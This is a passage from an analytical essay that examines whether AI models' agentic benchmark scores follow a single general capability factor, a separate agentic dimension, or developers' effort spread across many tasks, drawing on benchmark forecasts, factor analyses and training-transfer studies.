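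Each agentic benchmark had two forecasts, except RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. The "low-elicitation" forecast was for models in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. The "high-elicitation" forecast was for the best publicly reported results, which often come from scaffolds tuned to the benchmark. Scores could differ widely between the two setups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62% in the best public scaffold.

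For January 2026, they forecast scores of 54% (low) and 87% (high) on SWE-bench Verified, and 55% (low) and 66% (high) on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. On RE-Bench, they forecast a score of 0.73, where 1 is the level of human experts.

The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was slightly too optimistic. Hugging Face (2025) lists the record in late December 2025 as Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%, about six points below the forecast. The *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard on There's AI For That lists 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, so the best score passed the forecast level about three months late.

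The low forecast was far too pessimistic. In a February 2026 comparison that gave every model only a command line, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of the tasks, according to gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026). That is 23 points above the forecast, with an even simpler scaffold than Pimpale and colleagues used. They had expected models in a simple scaffold to reach 90% in January 2028, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) shows Claude Opus 5 at 97% by 1 September 2026 in mini-SWE-agent, another minimal scaffold.

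The second miss may not count against the view that agentic performance follows general capability, because the forecast had two steps and either could have failed. Chatbot Arena ratings may have risen faster than the straight line through earlier models, in which case the relation between general capability and agentic performance could still have held. Or models may have become better agents than earlier models with the same rating, which would suggest a separate agentic skill. The final scores don't distinguish between these explanations. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the new reasoning models.

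The effect of the scaffold had also shrunk. The two missed forecasts were 33 points apart, whereas Claude Opus 4.5's results with and without an elaborate setup differed by about 4 points. By 2026, the models could evidently do much of what tuned scaffolds had done for them in 2024.

### Two factors for 133 benchmarks

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) ran a much larger test of prediction in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23% of the table of models and benchmarks. They found that the table is approximately "rank 2". If it were exactly rank 2, each score could be calculated from the benchmark's average, two numbers for the model and two for the benchmark.

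They had two kinds of evidence for this. When they hid some scores and filled the gaps with different numbers of factors, two factors gave the smallest errors. They also looked at blocks of the table with no gaps, where two factors always accounted for more than 90% of the variance among models:

| Benchmarks | Models | First factor | First two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90% | 98% |
| 7 | 11 | 78% | 91% |
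| 10 | 7 | 87% | 95% |
| 13 | 6 | 90% | 96% |

The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems because the complete blocks are small. Four benchmarks can have at most four components, and six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, however many benchmarks they are tested on. The result for hidden scores is better evidence because it uses the whole table. But it only identifies how many factors are most useful for prediction, and a real third factor could make predictions worse if there were too few scores to estimate it well.

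Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a predictor called BenchPress on this structure. It applies a logit transformation to percentage scores, then predicts each score by combining the model's average level, the benchmark's average level and a correction from two factors. Its median error on hidden scores was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points for guessing each benchmark's average. They also adapted the method of Ruan and colleagues to the same table, where its median error was 5.9 points at best, although that method was designed for much more complete data. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, BenchPress had a median error of 4.4 points.

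They also searched for a small set of benchmarks that would predict the rest. The best five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 and a model's rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. None of the five is agentic, yet they predicted the models' other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set, which replaced three of them with two mathematics tests and the code-editing test Aider Polyglot, had an error of 4.55 points.

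This appears to support the view strongly, since the other scores include results from 26 benchmarks of agentic work and tool use, but there are two reasons to discount the figure somewhat. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, so the set would probably do less well on new data. They also counted the five known scores as predictions with zero error. The average model had 31 scores in the table, so these made up as much as a sixth of the predictions.

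In a stricter test, they predicted the scores of 27 models using only models released earlier, plus a few of each new model's own scores chosen at random. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The known scores again counted as zero errors, which affects the ten-score median most. For example, Grok 3 Beta had only 21 scores, so revealing ten made nearly half its errors zero, and its median error fell to 0.5.

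A median error of four or five points also allows much larger errors on individual predictions. BenchPress's prediction intervals had to be about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90% of the time. It ordered two models correctly 92% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart, and 84% of the time across all pairs that weren't tied. It therefore predicts a model's rough level well but is less reliable for deciding which of two close competitors is the better agent.

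### Whether agentic scores are harder to predict

In this table, the second factor has long-context tests (which use very long documents) and coding tests at one end. At the other end are tests of agentic web search, such as a Chinese version of BrowseComp, and competition mathematics, such as AIME 2026, which has no agentic element. If agentic skill were the main thing that general capability leaves out, we might have expected this factor to separate agentic benchmarks from the rest.

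The second factor is hard to interpret, though. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated it after filling the gaps in the table, so about three-quarters of the values they used are estimates. The factor may also partly reflect release dates. Two of the five benchmarks at its search-and-mathematics end are contests from 2026, and the five models at the opposite end all came out between October 2024 and August 2025.

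A more direct test is whether agentic benchmarks help to predict one another. For each of 43 benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the others in its category and predicted its scores again. If agentic benchmarks shared a skill that other tests miss, removing the rest of the group should have made each one harder to predict. Across all categories combined, they found no significant change in prediction error (p = 0.73). This is the best evidence in their study that non-agentic tests are enough to predict agentic performance, but an effect confined to agentic benchmarks could disappear in the pooled result. They also classified SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench Hard as coding, so removing the "agentic" category left these two agentic benchmarks in the data.

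Other results suggest that agentic scores are somewhat less predictable. SWE-bench Verified correlates strongly with the mathematics tests AIME and MATH-500, but the correlations for Terminal-Bench are noisier. ComplexFuncBench, a test of tool use, is one of the five benchmarks hardest to predict from a single other benchmark. Its best predictor is another agentic benchmark, the airline version of tau-bench, but the median error is still 11 points.

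Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agentic benchmark, was also chosen fairly early in the search for informative benchmarks, as the most useful addition after the first five. In a separate search for the benchmarks that best preserve the ranking of models, the second choice after GPQA Diamond was BrowseComp, which raised the accuracy from 78.9% to 82.5%. Part of any such gain is automatic, because a known score counts as correct. When the search was limited to cheap benchmarks, the second choice was MMLU-Pro, which isn't agentic but still brought the accuracy to 81.7%, so agentic benchmarks add little information here, if any.

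### Prediction and a shared cause

PC-1 could predict agentic performance well without measuring an ability that causes it. In the tests by Pimpale and colleagues, release date alone predicted the scores of leading models with an error of about 12 points. A later date does not itself make a model more capable, but better training methods and more compute arrive with time. PC-1 predicts better than release date, so it must reflect more than the general upward trend. But it could still reflect something other than an ability, such as a company's budget, since a company with more money can buy better data for both mathematics and agentic tasks.

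Small samples of leading models make this problem worse. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a correlation of 0.99 between GDPval, the test of professional work, and WideSearch, a test of agentic search. But they used only five models to calculate it, and they caution against concluding that one kind of task predicts the other.

The age of the evidence also matters. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues described models as trained for language and code, and considered it very uncertain whether those skills would transfer to tasks that take many rounds of action. If developers were paying little attention to agentic work then, their efforts could not easily have produced the correlation, so a shared ability is the more natural explanation. By 2026, developers were reporting agentic scores with each new release, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that benchmark results influence what developers choose to improve.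 Their table is far larger than the 2024 table, but its correlations are easier to explain without a shared ability.

A better test would be to train a model further so that it becomes a better agent. If the observational scaling law holds, its scores on standard benchmarks should also rise, by about as much as the law implies. If those scores stayed the same, S could not be the only thing that determines agentic performance.

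## The view that agentic performance is partly a separate dimension

On this view, general capability matters a great deal to an agent, but so do persistence, error recovery, tool use and keeping track of state. Question-answering tests barely measure these skills, and developers can train them separately. For example, an agent configuring a server may issue hundreds of commands before anything checks the result. Unlike a model answering a GPQA question, it has to keep track of which settings it has changed, notice when a command has failed silently, repair the damage and carry on.

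### What long tasks add

*LEAD* (2026) describes how accuracy drops over long sequences of reasoning steps, even when every step is simple. It describes the same problem in larger models, although they get more of the individual steps right. As in the earlier twenty-step example, this compounding of errors doesn't require a second skill.

Error recovery is a better candidate for a separate skill. Suppose two models each make a mistake on 2% of the steps in a fifty-step task. If one never repairs its mistakes and the other repairs half of them, the first finishes 36% of such tasks and the second about 60%. A test that allows only one answer per question could give both models the same score.

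Recovering from mistakes also gets harder as a task goes on. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes backups too early, which can make a later mistake impossible to undo. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from an early mistake, while agents that first looked ahead to where a sequence of steps would lead recovered consistently. The paper attributes the failures to how the agents choose steps, not to the model's capacity. If that is right, recovery can vary while general capability stays the same, but some of the variation may come from the scaffold.

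*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues more broadly for separating execution from planning and knowledge. Even with a perfect plan and all the necessary knowledge, a model will make mistakes in carrying out a long task, and researchers have sometimes attributed these mistakes to poor reasoning. This is a good conceptual distinction, but it doesn't establish a separate statistical dimension, because distinct traits can be strongly correlated, as height and arm length are.

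Persistence may already be part of the general factor. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) raises the possibility that gains on the ECI come largely from models being able to reason coherently over longer contexts. If so, a model that got better at staying on track would improve on both mathematics and agentic benchmarks.

### Training for agentic work

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared base models' scores on general tests with their instruction-tuned versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU but differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Verified scores also correlated weakly with scores on GSM8K and a programming test.

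MMLU scores that barely differ between models can't correlate much with anything else, so this comparison is poor evidence about models in general. The MMLU scores also come from base models, while the agentic scores were measured after further training, which may have included a lot of agentic training for some models and little for others. The 30-point gap is therefore what we would expect if developers can train agentic skill separately. But Qin and colleagues' comparison doesn't show whether the same training would also have raised the models' general scores.

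Qin and colleagues then built a test of agentic potential for base models, which usually can't follow instructions well enough to work as agents. They turned records of successful software and research work into nearly 6,000 questions. In some, the model gets the first few steps of a task and has to choose the best next step or write the next command. They found that these questions predicted later agentic performance better than existing general benchmarks. Those benchmarks apparently leave out something useful about agentic work, but a question-and-answer test can measure some of it without letting the model act, if the questions come from agents' work.

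### Burnham's second component

In a 2025 component analysis for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham looked for a second dimension in the scores behind the ECI. He kept only benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. Where a model had results at several reasoning settings, he used its best score on each benchmark. He estimated missing scores from those of similar models, giving more weight to the closest ones.

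PC-1 accounted for about half the variance, a smaller share than in most earlier studies. All its weights were positive, and the twelve largest ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30, so no single kind of benchmark dominated it. PC-2 was borderline in a parallel analysis, and the remaining components looked like noise. Seven benchmarks supplied just over 80% of PC-2's squared weights:

| Benchmark | Task | Weight on PC-2 |
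|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated software company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Complex jobs on a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Jobs in ordinary desktop applications | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building automated factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting where a falling ball will land | −0.28 |
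| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

Burnham first thought that models high on PC-2 were good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague who saw the weights said the component was Claude. The five highest models were all Claude models, from the two 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI: GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o mini and two versions of GPT-4o. Burnham therefore named the component "Claudiness".

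PC-2 reflects the ability to operate a computer more than agentic skill in general. SWE-bench Verified and GSO, in which an agent tries to make software run faster, are both agentic, but they are among the twelve benchmarks with the largest weights on PC-1 and not among the seven listed above for PC-2. Ho and colleagues describe Claudiness as strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics, but the main coding benchmarks are also missing from PC-2's list. Weak vision fits awkwardly with computer use, because an agent working on a desktop has to interpret what is on the screen.

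### An ability or a company's priorities

Suppose one company collects training data for office work, desktop applications and games, while another concentrates on video and mathematics. The first company's models will score higher on all the computer tasks than expected from their general capability. Those benchmarks will then form a separate component, even if training on one of them doesn't improve scores on the others. A single agentic ability that differed between the two companies' models would produce the same pattern.

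Burnham thinks Anthropic was making Claude like this on purpose, and he takes the component as slight evidence that companies have to work on different abilities separately. The ten models at its ends are closer to a single comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI than to ten independent cases, because a company reuses data and methods from one release to the next. A better test would compare models from the same company. If the Claude models that beat their predicted scores on OSWorld also beat them on The Agent Company by more than other Claude models do, company priorities alone would be a less convincing explanation.

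### A model with four axes

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added human test results to Epoch AI's capability scale. This exposed a problem with using one scale. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. In September 2026, the lab replaced the single capability value with four, using multidimensional item response theory. In simplified form, its model is

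expected score = floor + (1 − floor) × σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ − difficulty)

The floor is the score from guessing, and σ is the S-shaped function used in the ECI. Each test-taker has four abilities, a₁ to a₄, and each benchmark has four positive weights, w₁ to w₄, which determine how much each ability counts. Because the formula adds the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. That assumption is questionable for agentic work, since knowing more chemistry won't help an agent that has lost track of which files it changed. The lab also tried a version in which doing well on a benchmark required all the relevant abilities at once, but the fit did not converge.

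The lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depended on it most exclusively:

- Fluid Intelligence: ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT.
- Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning: tests including GPQA's science questions and FrontierMath.
- Agentic Capabilities: GBAEval, the Remote Labor Index and SWE-Bench Pro. All three involve long tasks. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, and SWE-Bench Pro tests software engineering.
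- Legacy QA: older question-answering tests such as BoolQ and OpenBookQA.

This agentic axis includes software engineering, which is largely absent from Burnham's second component, so the two dimensions are not the same.

The lab compared the four-axis model with simpler ones using leave-one-out cross-validation, which measures how much probability a model gives to each score when that score is left out of the fitting. It adds up the logarithms of these probabilities, so a higher total means better predictions. To help the calculation converge, the final version assumed that more expert groups of people are at least as good as less expert ones on every axis. It also assumed that a new release in a language model family usually improves on the last, although the data could outweigh this assumption.

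| Version | Predictive score relative to the final version | Sets of axes found across runs |
|---|---|---|
| One axis | −1,000 ± 33 | One |
| Three axes, both assumptions | −191 ± 14 | Two |
| Four axes, neither assumption | −107 ± 18 | Two |
| Four axes, human ordering only | −109 ± 17 | Two |
| Four axes, both assumptions | 0 | One |

The data clearly favour several axes over one, and most of the improvement remains without either assumption. It is much less clear that an agentic axis is responsible for the improvement. The comparison included human scores and the puzzle tests that had made a single axis unworkable, so extra axes were bound to help. Three axes also achieved roughly four-fifths of the improvement. A more direct test would fit only AI models' scores, with and without an agentic axis.

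The four axes are also hard to determine from so little data. Only 6% of the cells in the score table are filled, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without both assumptions, different runs found different sets of axes that explained the scores about equally well.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten final runs gave different positions on the agentic axis from the other six. They placed nine small models from 2023 and 2024 lower, nine older models from 2022 and 2023 higher, and the human groups an average of 2.7 units lower. The human groups barely moved on the scientific axis. Both sets of runs fit the scores equally well. The results for leading models did not change, so the agentic axis is more useful for comparing those models with one another than for comparing them with people or early models.

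The lab did not report how strongly the four axes correlate. This is a serious gap, because if models' positions on the axes correlate strongly, the four axes are mostly one dimension. The assumption that new releases improve probably raises the correlations, since it encourages the abilities to rise together.

Which dimensions appear also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) applied multidimensional item response theory to 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions. It found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning, and the same two appeared each time the researchers repeated the analysis. Ten of its sixteen benchmarks were safety tests and six were reasoning tests, so the analysis could not have found an agentic dimension. Although BBQ, a test of social bias, was one of the safety tests, it correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at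 all with safety. A test with "agent" in its name could likewise measure mostly general capability.

### Noise, missing scores and untested models

The best objection to a separate agentic dimension is that the small components left after accounting for general capability may not measure skills. They could instead reflect noise, the way missing scores were filled in, or which models have scores on which benchmarks.

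Burnham's parallel analysis doesn't settle whether his second component is noise. The test can miss a real second factor, as it did in the two-group example, but filling in missing scores from similar models can also make noise look like a real factor. If a few Claude models have high scores on OSUniverse, other Claude models with no score will probably get high estimates, and the same can happen on OSWorld. The two benchmarks then appear to give similar results for models that were tested on neither. This makes the second component look more significant than it is, unless the random tables had the same gaps and were filled in the same way.

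An amateur analysis of Epoch AI's data, *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks*, began with 577 models and 50 benchmarks and replaced missing scores with averages. The benchmarks then grouped mainly by release date, because that determined which models had been tested on them. The analysis next compared each pair of benchmarks using only the models they had in common, which left 27 benchmarks. One group now contained SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench, GDPval, a test of multi-step tool use, a website-building test and, oddly, chess puzzles. Three clustering methods all produced this group, so filling in missing scores can't be the only reason agentic benchmarks resemble one another.

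But METR's time horizons, GSO and a command-line version of SWE-bench ended up in another group, with ARC-AGI and FrontierMath. No obvious skill would separate two versions of SWE-bench. The age of the models may still explain the split, because the analysis standardised each benchmark's scores across all the models tested on it. A middling recent model would look average on a benchmark where only recent models were tested, but well above average on one where old models were tested too. The two benchmarks would then seem different even if they measured the same thing.

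This problem especially affects agentic benchmarks because most are recent. In Krakauer's table, early models have no scores on SWE-bench, and late models have none on older tests such as HellaSwag. The four-axis model doesn't fill gaps with estimated scores, but its data have a similar pattern of gaps. The eight benchmarks that most purely define its Legacy QA axis have no results for models released after mid-2024. That axis may therefore partly separate old benchmarks from new ones, and the agentic axis could have the same weakness if its benchmarks lack results for older models.

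The ADeLe Team, whose own method rates tasks on 18 abilities chosen in advance, gives another reason why the choice of models affects which factors emerge. An ability that every model has, or that none has, creates no differences between models and so can't appear as a factor. An agentic dimension could therefore have been real in 2024 and 2025, when some companies had trained for computer use much more than others, and then faded as the rest caught up. The team also criticises Burnham for using mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, which is a little unfair because half of the twelve benchmarks weighted most heavily in his first component involve writing code or playing games.

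## The view that the factor reflects developers' effort on many tasks at once

If companies train their models for mathematics, coding and computer use at the same time, scores on all three will rise together even if the three skills are unrelated. On this view, the general factor mostly measures how much work a company has put into its models across many tasks. It can predict agentic performance very well, but only while companies keep working on agentic tasks along with the others.

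### The deep world and the contingent world

The "deep" and "contingent" worlds in Burnham's article for Epoch AI are opposite extremes. In the deep world, a developer can only raise the one underlying ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, improving each ability takes completely separate work.

The history of AI includes both narrow and general systems. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict text from the web, yet they beat programs built for particular language tasks.

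A small example shows why benchmark scores look the same in both worlds. Suppose there are ten unrelated skills, and a developer's model reaches this level on each:

skill = 2 × budget + luck

Budget is the developer's distance from the average budget, in standard deviations. Luck is a separate random number for each skill, also with a standard deviation of 1. Budget then contributes 2² = 4 to the variance of each skill and luck contributes 1, for a total of 5. Any two skills share only the budget part, so they correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. The first eigenvalue for the ten skills is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so PC-1 accounts for 82% of the variance.

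Now replace the word "budget" with "ability". The formula describes the deep world, and every correlation stays the same.

If budgets were public, we could compare developers who spent the same amount. Among them, the correlations would disappear in the contingent example but remain in the deep world, as long as some developers got more ability for their money. The available substitutes for budget, release date and model size, are poor. PC-1 still accounted for 77% of the variance after Krakauer removed the effect of release date, but companies' budgets also differ within any given month. In the 591-model study, Ilić and Gignac found that the number of parameters accounted for about a quarter of the variance in their general factor. Neither release date nor size is the whole explanation. "Effort" also includes data quality and staff skill, which are much harder to measure.

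### The same dispute about human intelligence

Psychologists have argued about this since 1904, when Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared schoolchildren's ability to tell apart similar sounds, lights and weights with other people's ratings of their intelligence. In a village school, the correlations between the sensory tests and the ratings averaged 0.38. But the ratings correlated at 0.55 with one another, and the sensory tests at 0.25, so each set evidently measured its common element inaccurately. Spearman corrected for this by dividing 0.38 by √(0.55 × 0.25), which gives about 1. He concluded that the sensory tests and the ratings had the same common element.

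Spearman then proposed, as a general law, that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets allow for more than one cause, although summaries of his theory usually give only one.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, answered Spearman with an example that used dice. He imagined ten tests, each scored by adding up certain dice. Thirty-six of the dice counted towards several tests, but never more than five, and another 109 counted towards only one. Two tests correlated to the extent that they shared dice. For example, a test with 20 dice and another with 21 shared five, so they should correlate at 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

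Thomson and his students threw all 145 dice 36 times, once for each pupil in an imaginary class, and applied Spearman's criterion for a general factor. The scores easily met it, although no die counted towards all ten tests. Thomson also calculated the correlations his design should produce. They differed by an average of only 0.016 from those of a design with a real general factor, and he estimated that telling the two apart would take more than a thousand subjects.

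He claimed that correlations of this kind couldn't settle whether general ability was real, but he didn't conclude that it was a fiction. In a note responding to Spearman's comments, he granted that his arrangement of dice was not random, but pointed out that the criterion would wrongly accept it and many other arrangements.

A third explanation came in 2006 from van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*. They compare the mind to a lake. If the water, plants and fish in some lakes are all in better condition than in others, this may be because each helps the others to thrive, and there is no need for a general factor of lakes. In their mutualism model, abilities similarly help one another to grow. Each has its own limit, and in their main simulation it eventually settles at

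level = own limit + 0.05 × (sum of the other abilities' levels)

They simulated 16 abilities in 1,000 people. The limits averaged 3 and were unrelated, so someone with a high limit for memory was no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for language. If the abilities had not helped each other, they would have stopped at about 3 and would not have correlated. Instead they reached about 12 and correlated at about 0.5, because a high limit for one ability raised all the others a little. A single factor fitted the simulated scores well. The results looked much like those of another simulation in which the limits were correlated, as they would be if they had a common cause.

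### Which explanations could apply to language models

Thomson's explanation is the easiest to extend to agentic tasks. These tasks and other benchmarks require some of the same skills, so their scores should correlate even if there is no general ability. The explanation also avoids the contingent world's least plausible assumption, that improving each ability takes completely unrelated work.

Van der Maas and colleagues summarise objections to Thomson's theory in humans. One is that some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, although a narrow test should use few components. Language models present a similar puzzle. Agentic tasks seem to need more components than science questions do, so we might expect them to have higher loadings, but Terminal-Bench and tau-bench loaded lower than GPQA Diamond in the ten-benchmark study by Haznitrama and colleagues. The reason may be that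 chance affects some benchmarks more than others. Another objection is that brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest, whereas damage to shared components should have broad effects. Researchers could run the equivalent test on a model by disabling parts of its network.

Mutualism requires abilities to develop together over time, which could happen during training. A model that reads better can learn more mathematics from textbooks. In reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, a model that never succeeds has little to learn from. Good programming skills could therefore help a model start learning agentic work. This is plausible, but the simulations by van der Maas and colleagues show only that such a process can produce a general factor, and their parameter values were fairly arbitrary.

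A single cause like Spearman's would have to vary in amount between models. Krakauer suggests that the general factor would have a real mechanism if it came from the transformer architecture or from the training objective of predicting text. But an architecture that every model shares can't explain why some models score higher than others. The compute and data used in a model's initial training are better candidates.

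Krakauer also looked for a mechanism by checking whether the same benchmarks stayed correlated in successive periods after the general factor (PC-1) was removed. With four benchmarks, four of the six residual correlations kept the same sign, which Krakauer took as evidence of real differences in how models compute. But all four were negative, and removing PC-1 tends to make residual correlations negative. In the five-benchmark version, the strongest positive correlation, between MATH and GPQA Diamond, fell from 0.92 to 0.13. The periods contained only eight and seven models, so the results are weak evidence either way about what causes the factor.

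### Intelligence or achievement

If the factor reflects developers' effort on many tasks at once, models are like pupils who do well in every subject because they have good teachers in every subject. We could tell from their marks how much they had learned, but little about how they would cope with a subject nobody had taught them.

Ilić and Gignac asked which of the two their factor represents, but left the question open and chose the neutral name "artificial general ability". Krakauer nevertheless describes them as having settled on achievement. The mean correlation between their tests was 0.73, compared with a typical 0.45 to 0.50 in people, but they give several reasons not to read too much into the difference. The tests for language models were longer and more reliable, and they covered a narrower range of abilities. None was a good test of fluid intelligence, so the study could hardly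 have found a separate fluid factor.

*On the Measure of a Model*, by Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), recommends dropping the question of why a model performs well across many tasks. They argue that such performance is enough to make a model general, and that calling the reason "intelligence" adds nothing to the evaluation. That may be good advice for someone choosing a model, but it is less helpful to a developer, because two models with identical scores could respond very differently to further training, depending on why their scores are high.

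### Benchmarks that follow the models

Developers decide what to improve partly by looking at benchmarks, and benchmark designers decide what to test by looking at models. Human intelligence testing has no real equivalent of this feedback loop. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, August 2026) argues that the loop can distort any capability index.

If designers add many difficult coding benchmarks to an index, the index gives more weight to coding, and a new model that is especially good at coding will appear to be far ahead of the trend in general capability. Lewis suspects that something like this happened in 2024, when progress on the ECI seemed to speed up. Reasoning models arrived at about that time, but so did many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The newer benchmarks in the ECI have slopes about 1.5 times as steep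 as the older ones, so they separate models of similar ability more sharply. The statistical model is supposed to correct for differences in slope, but the correction relies on the assumption that the curve relating capability to score has the same basic shape for every benchmark.

METR's time horizons also began to rise faster in 2024, but Lewis argues that this may not independently confirm the ECI's acceleration. METR's shortest tasks, about a quarter of the total, are mostly single software actions, while most of the rest are longer jobs. Because small gains on each action compound over a long job, steady progress would look slow while models were mastering the short tasks and faster once they moved on to the long ones. The ECI and METR's time horizons could both show an acceleration because models had reached tests that exaggerate the differences between models.

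Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may have steeper slopes, which the ECI handles correctly, and the acceleration may be real. The critique also applies more to the size of improvements than to the ranking of models. Two measures could both misstate how much models improved in 2024 and still rank them correctly. But their agreement that progress sped up is much weaker evidence than it would be if researchers had chosen the tests without looking at the models.

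### Tests that could distinguish the explanations

To tell the two worlds apart, Burnham proposes giving models an unusual test that no developer has prepared for. In the deep world, scores on it should still follow general capability. Burnham sees two difficulties with this approach. Outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual. And a benchmark gets more attention when the best models do badly on it, so the well-known "unusual" tests are not a fair sample.

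*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), gives some idea of what such a test might show. They adapted tests of human abilities to cover ten areas, each worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 in total and GPT-5 scored 57, but the gains were uneven. Mathematics rose from 4 to 10 and reasoning about new problems from 0 to 7, while speed stayed at 3 and storing new long-term memories stayed at 0. If one ability determined all the scores, we would expect more even gains. However, storing memories may need a component that both models lacked, and a comparison of two models from one company is weak evidence.

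Training experiments are more direct, because the explanations make different predictions. Suppose that a developer trains one ability until its score rises by 6 points:

| Explanation | What happens to other scores |
|---|---|
| One shared ability (the deep world) | They all rise, by 6 points if the loadings are equal |
| Overlapping components (Thomson) | They rise only on tasks that use the components that improved |
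| Mutualism, with the values in the simulation above | Each rises by about 1 point |
| Separate abilities (the contingent world) | They stay the same |

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with agentic scores. The researchers used reinforcement learning to further train Kimi K2.7 Code, a coding model from Moonshot AI, on 1,700 agentic coding tasks written by experts. Its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. Some of these benchmarks came out after the training tasks were collected, which makes it less likely that the model had already seen the answers.

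The model also improved in two scaffolds it had never used in training. In one, it completed five of the twenty very long tasks in SWE-Marathon, up from one, although chance could easily explain part of that difference. In the other, it scored 14.6 points above the original model's published result on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The researchers compared the model's attempts at the same tasks before and after training and concluded that it had gained little new knowledge and that what carried over was "a way of finishing work".

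This result is hard to reconcile with a strictly contingent world, where training on one set of tasks shouldn't help with another. But it doesn't establish the deep world, because the training tasks have a lot in common with benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench. Thomson's overlapping components or a separate agentic skill would explain the result equally well. To support the deep world, the same training would also have to raise scores on something like GPQA's science questions.

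A better test of whether there is a single ability is whether training on mathematics makes a model a better agent. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) comes fairly close to this test. It describes models that learned to use a code interpreter by solving mathematics problems and then used it effectively on other kinds of reasoning tasks. Using a tool is part of agentic work, but these tasks are much narrower than configuring a server or serving a customer.

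*InsightEmb* (2026) measured an agent's performance in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The researchers trained a retriever, a program that finds useful advice for the agent's current situation. A retriever trained on mathematics helped the agent more than one trained on ALFWorld itself, even though the ALFWorld training set was larger. Mathematics and household tasks evidently share some useful structure. But the researchers didn't train the agent's own model, so the experiment doesn't show that learning mathematics makes a model a better agent.

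Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models learned to pick the best of several candidate answers. Training on mathematics made them better at choosing code, but training on code helped only slightly with mathematics. Mutualism allows for this, since one ability can help a second more than the second helps the first. A simpler explanation is that the code training was less effective overall, because the automatic tests used to check programs sometimes pass faulty ones.

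*GlyphBench* (2026) trains identical copies of a small model separately on games, mathematics and code, then tests them all on a different set of reasoning problems. This design would suit the question well. Adding agentic tests and a copy trained on agentic tasks would show how far each kind of training carries over to the others.

### Whether developers must train agentic skill on purpose

If the factor reflects a deep general ability, a company could neglect agentic training and still end up with a good agent, as long as its model kept improving in general. If the factor is instead contingent on developers working on many tasks at once, the company would have to train for each gain separately. Even "agentic skill" would then be too broad a category, because training a model to operate a desktop wouldn't teach it to handle customers' complaints.

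Burnham notes that companies are investing heavily in specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. This suggests that they don't expect agentic skill to develop without targeted training, and Burnham considers it stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claude's distinctive profile of scores. It isn't decisive, because training in an environment built for legal work might also improve a model's accounting.

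The Kimi experiment suggests an intermediate answer, at least for coding. Deliberate agentic training produced large gains that extended to benchmarks and scaffolds outside the training set. If that holds more widely, companies will have to train for agentic work deliberately, but not for every task. How far the gains extend also matters for forecasts, because the less they carry over, the more future progress in agents depends on companies having the money to keep adding new kinds of training.

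## Whether agentic benchmarks form a factor of their own

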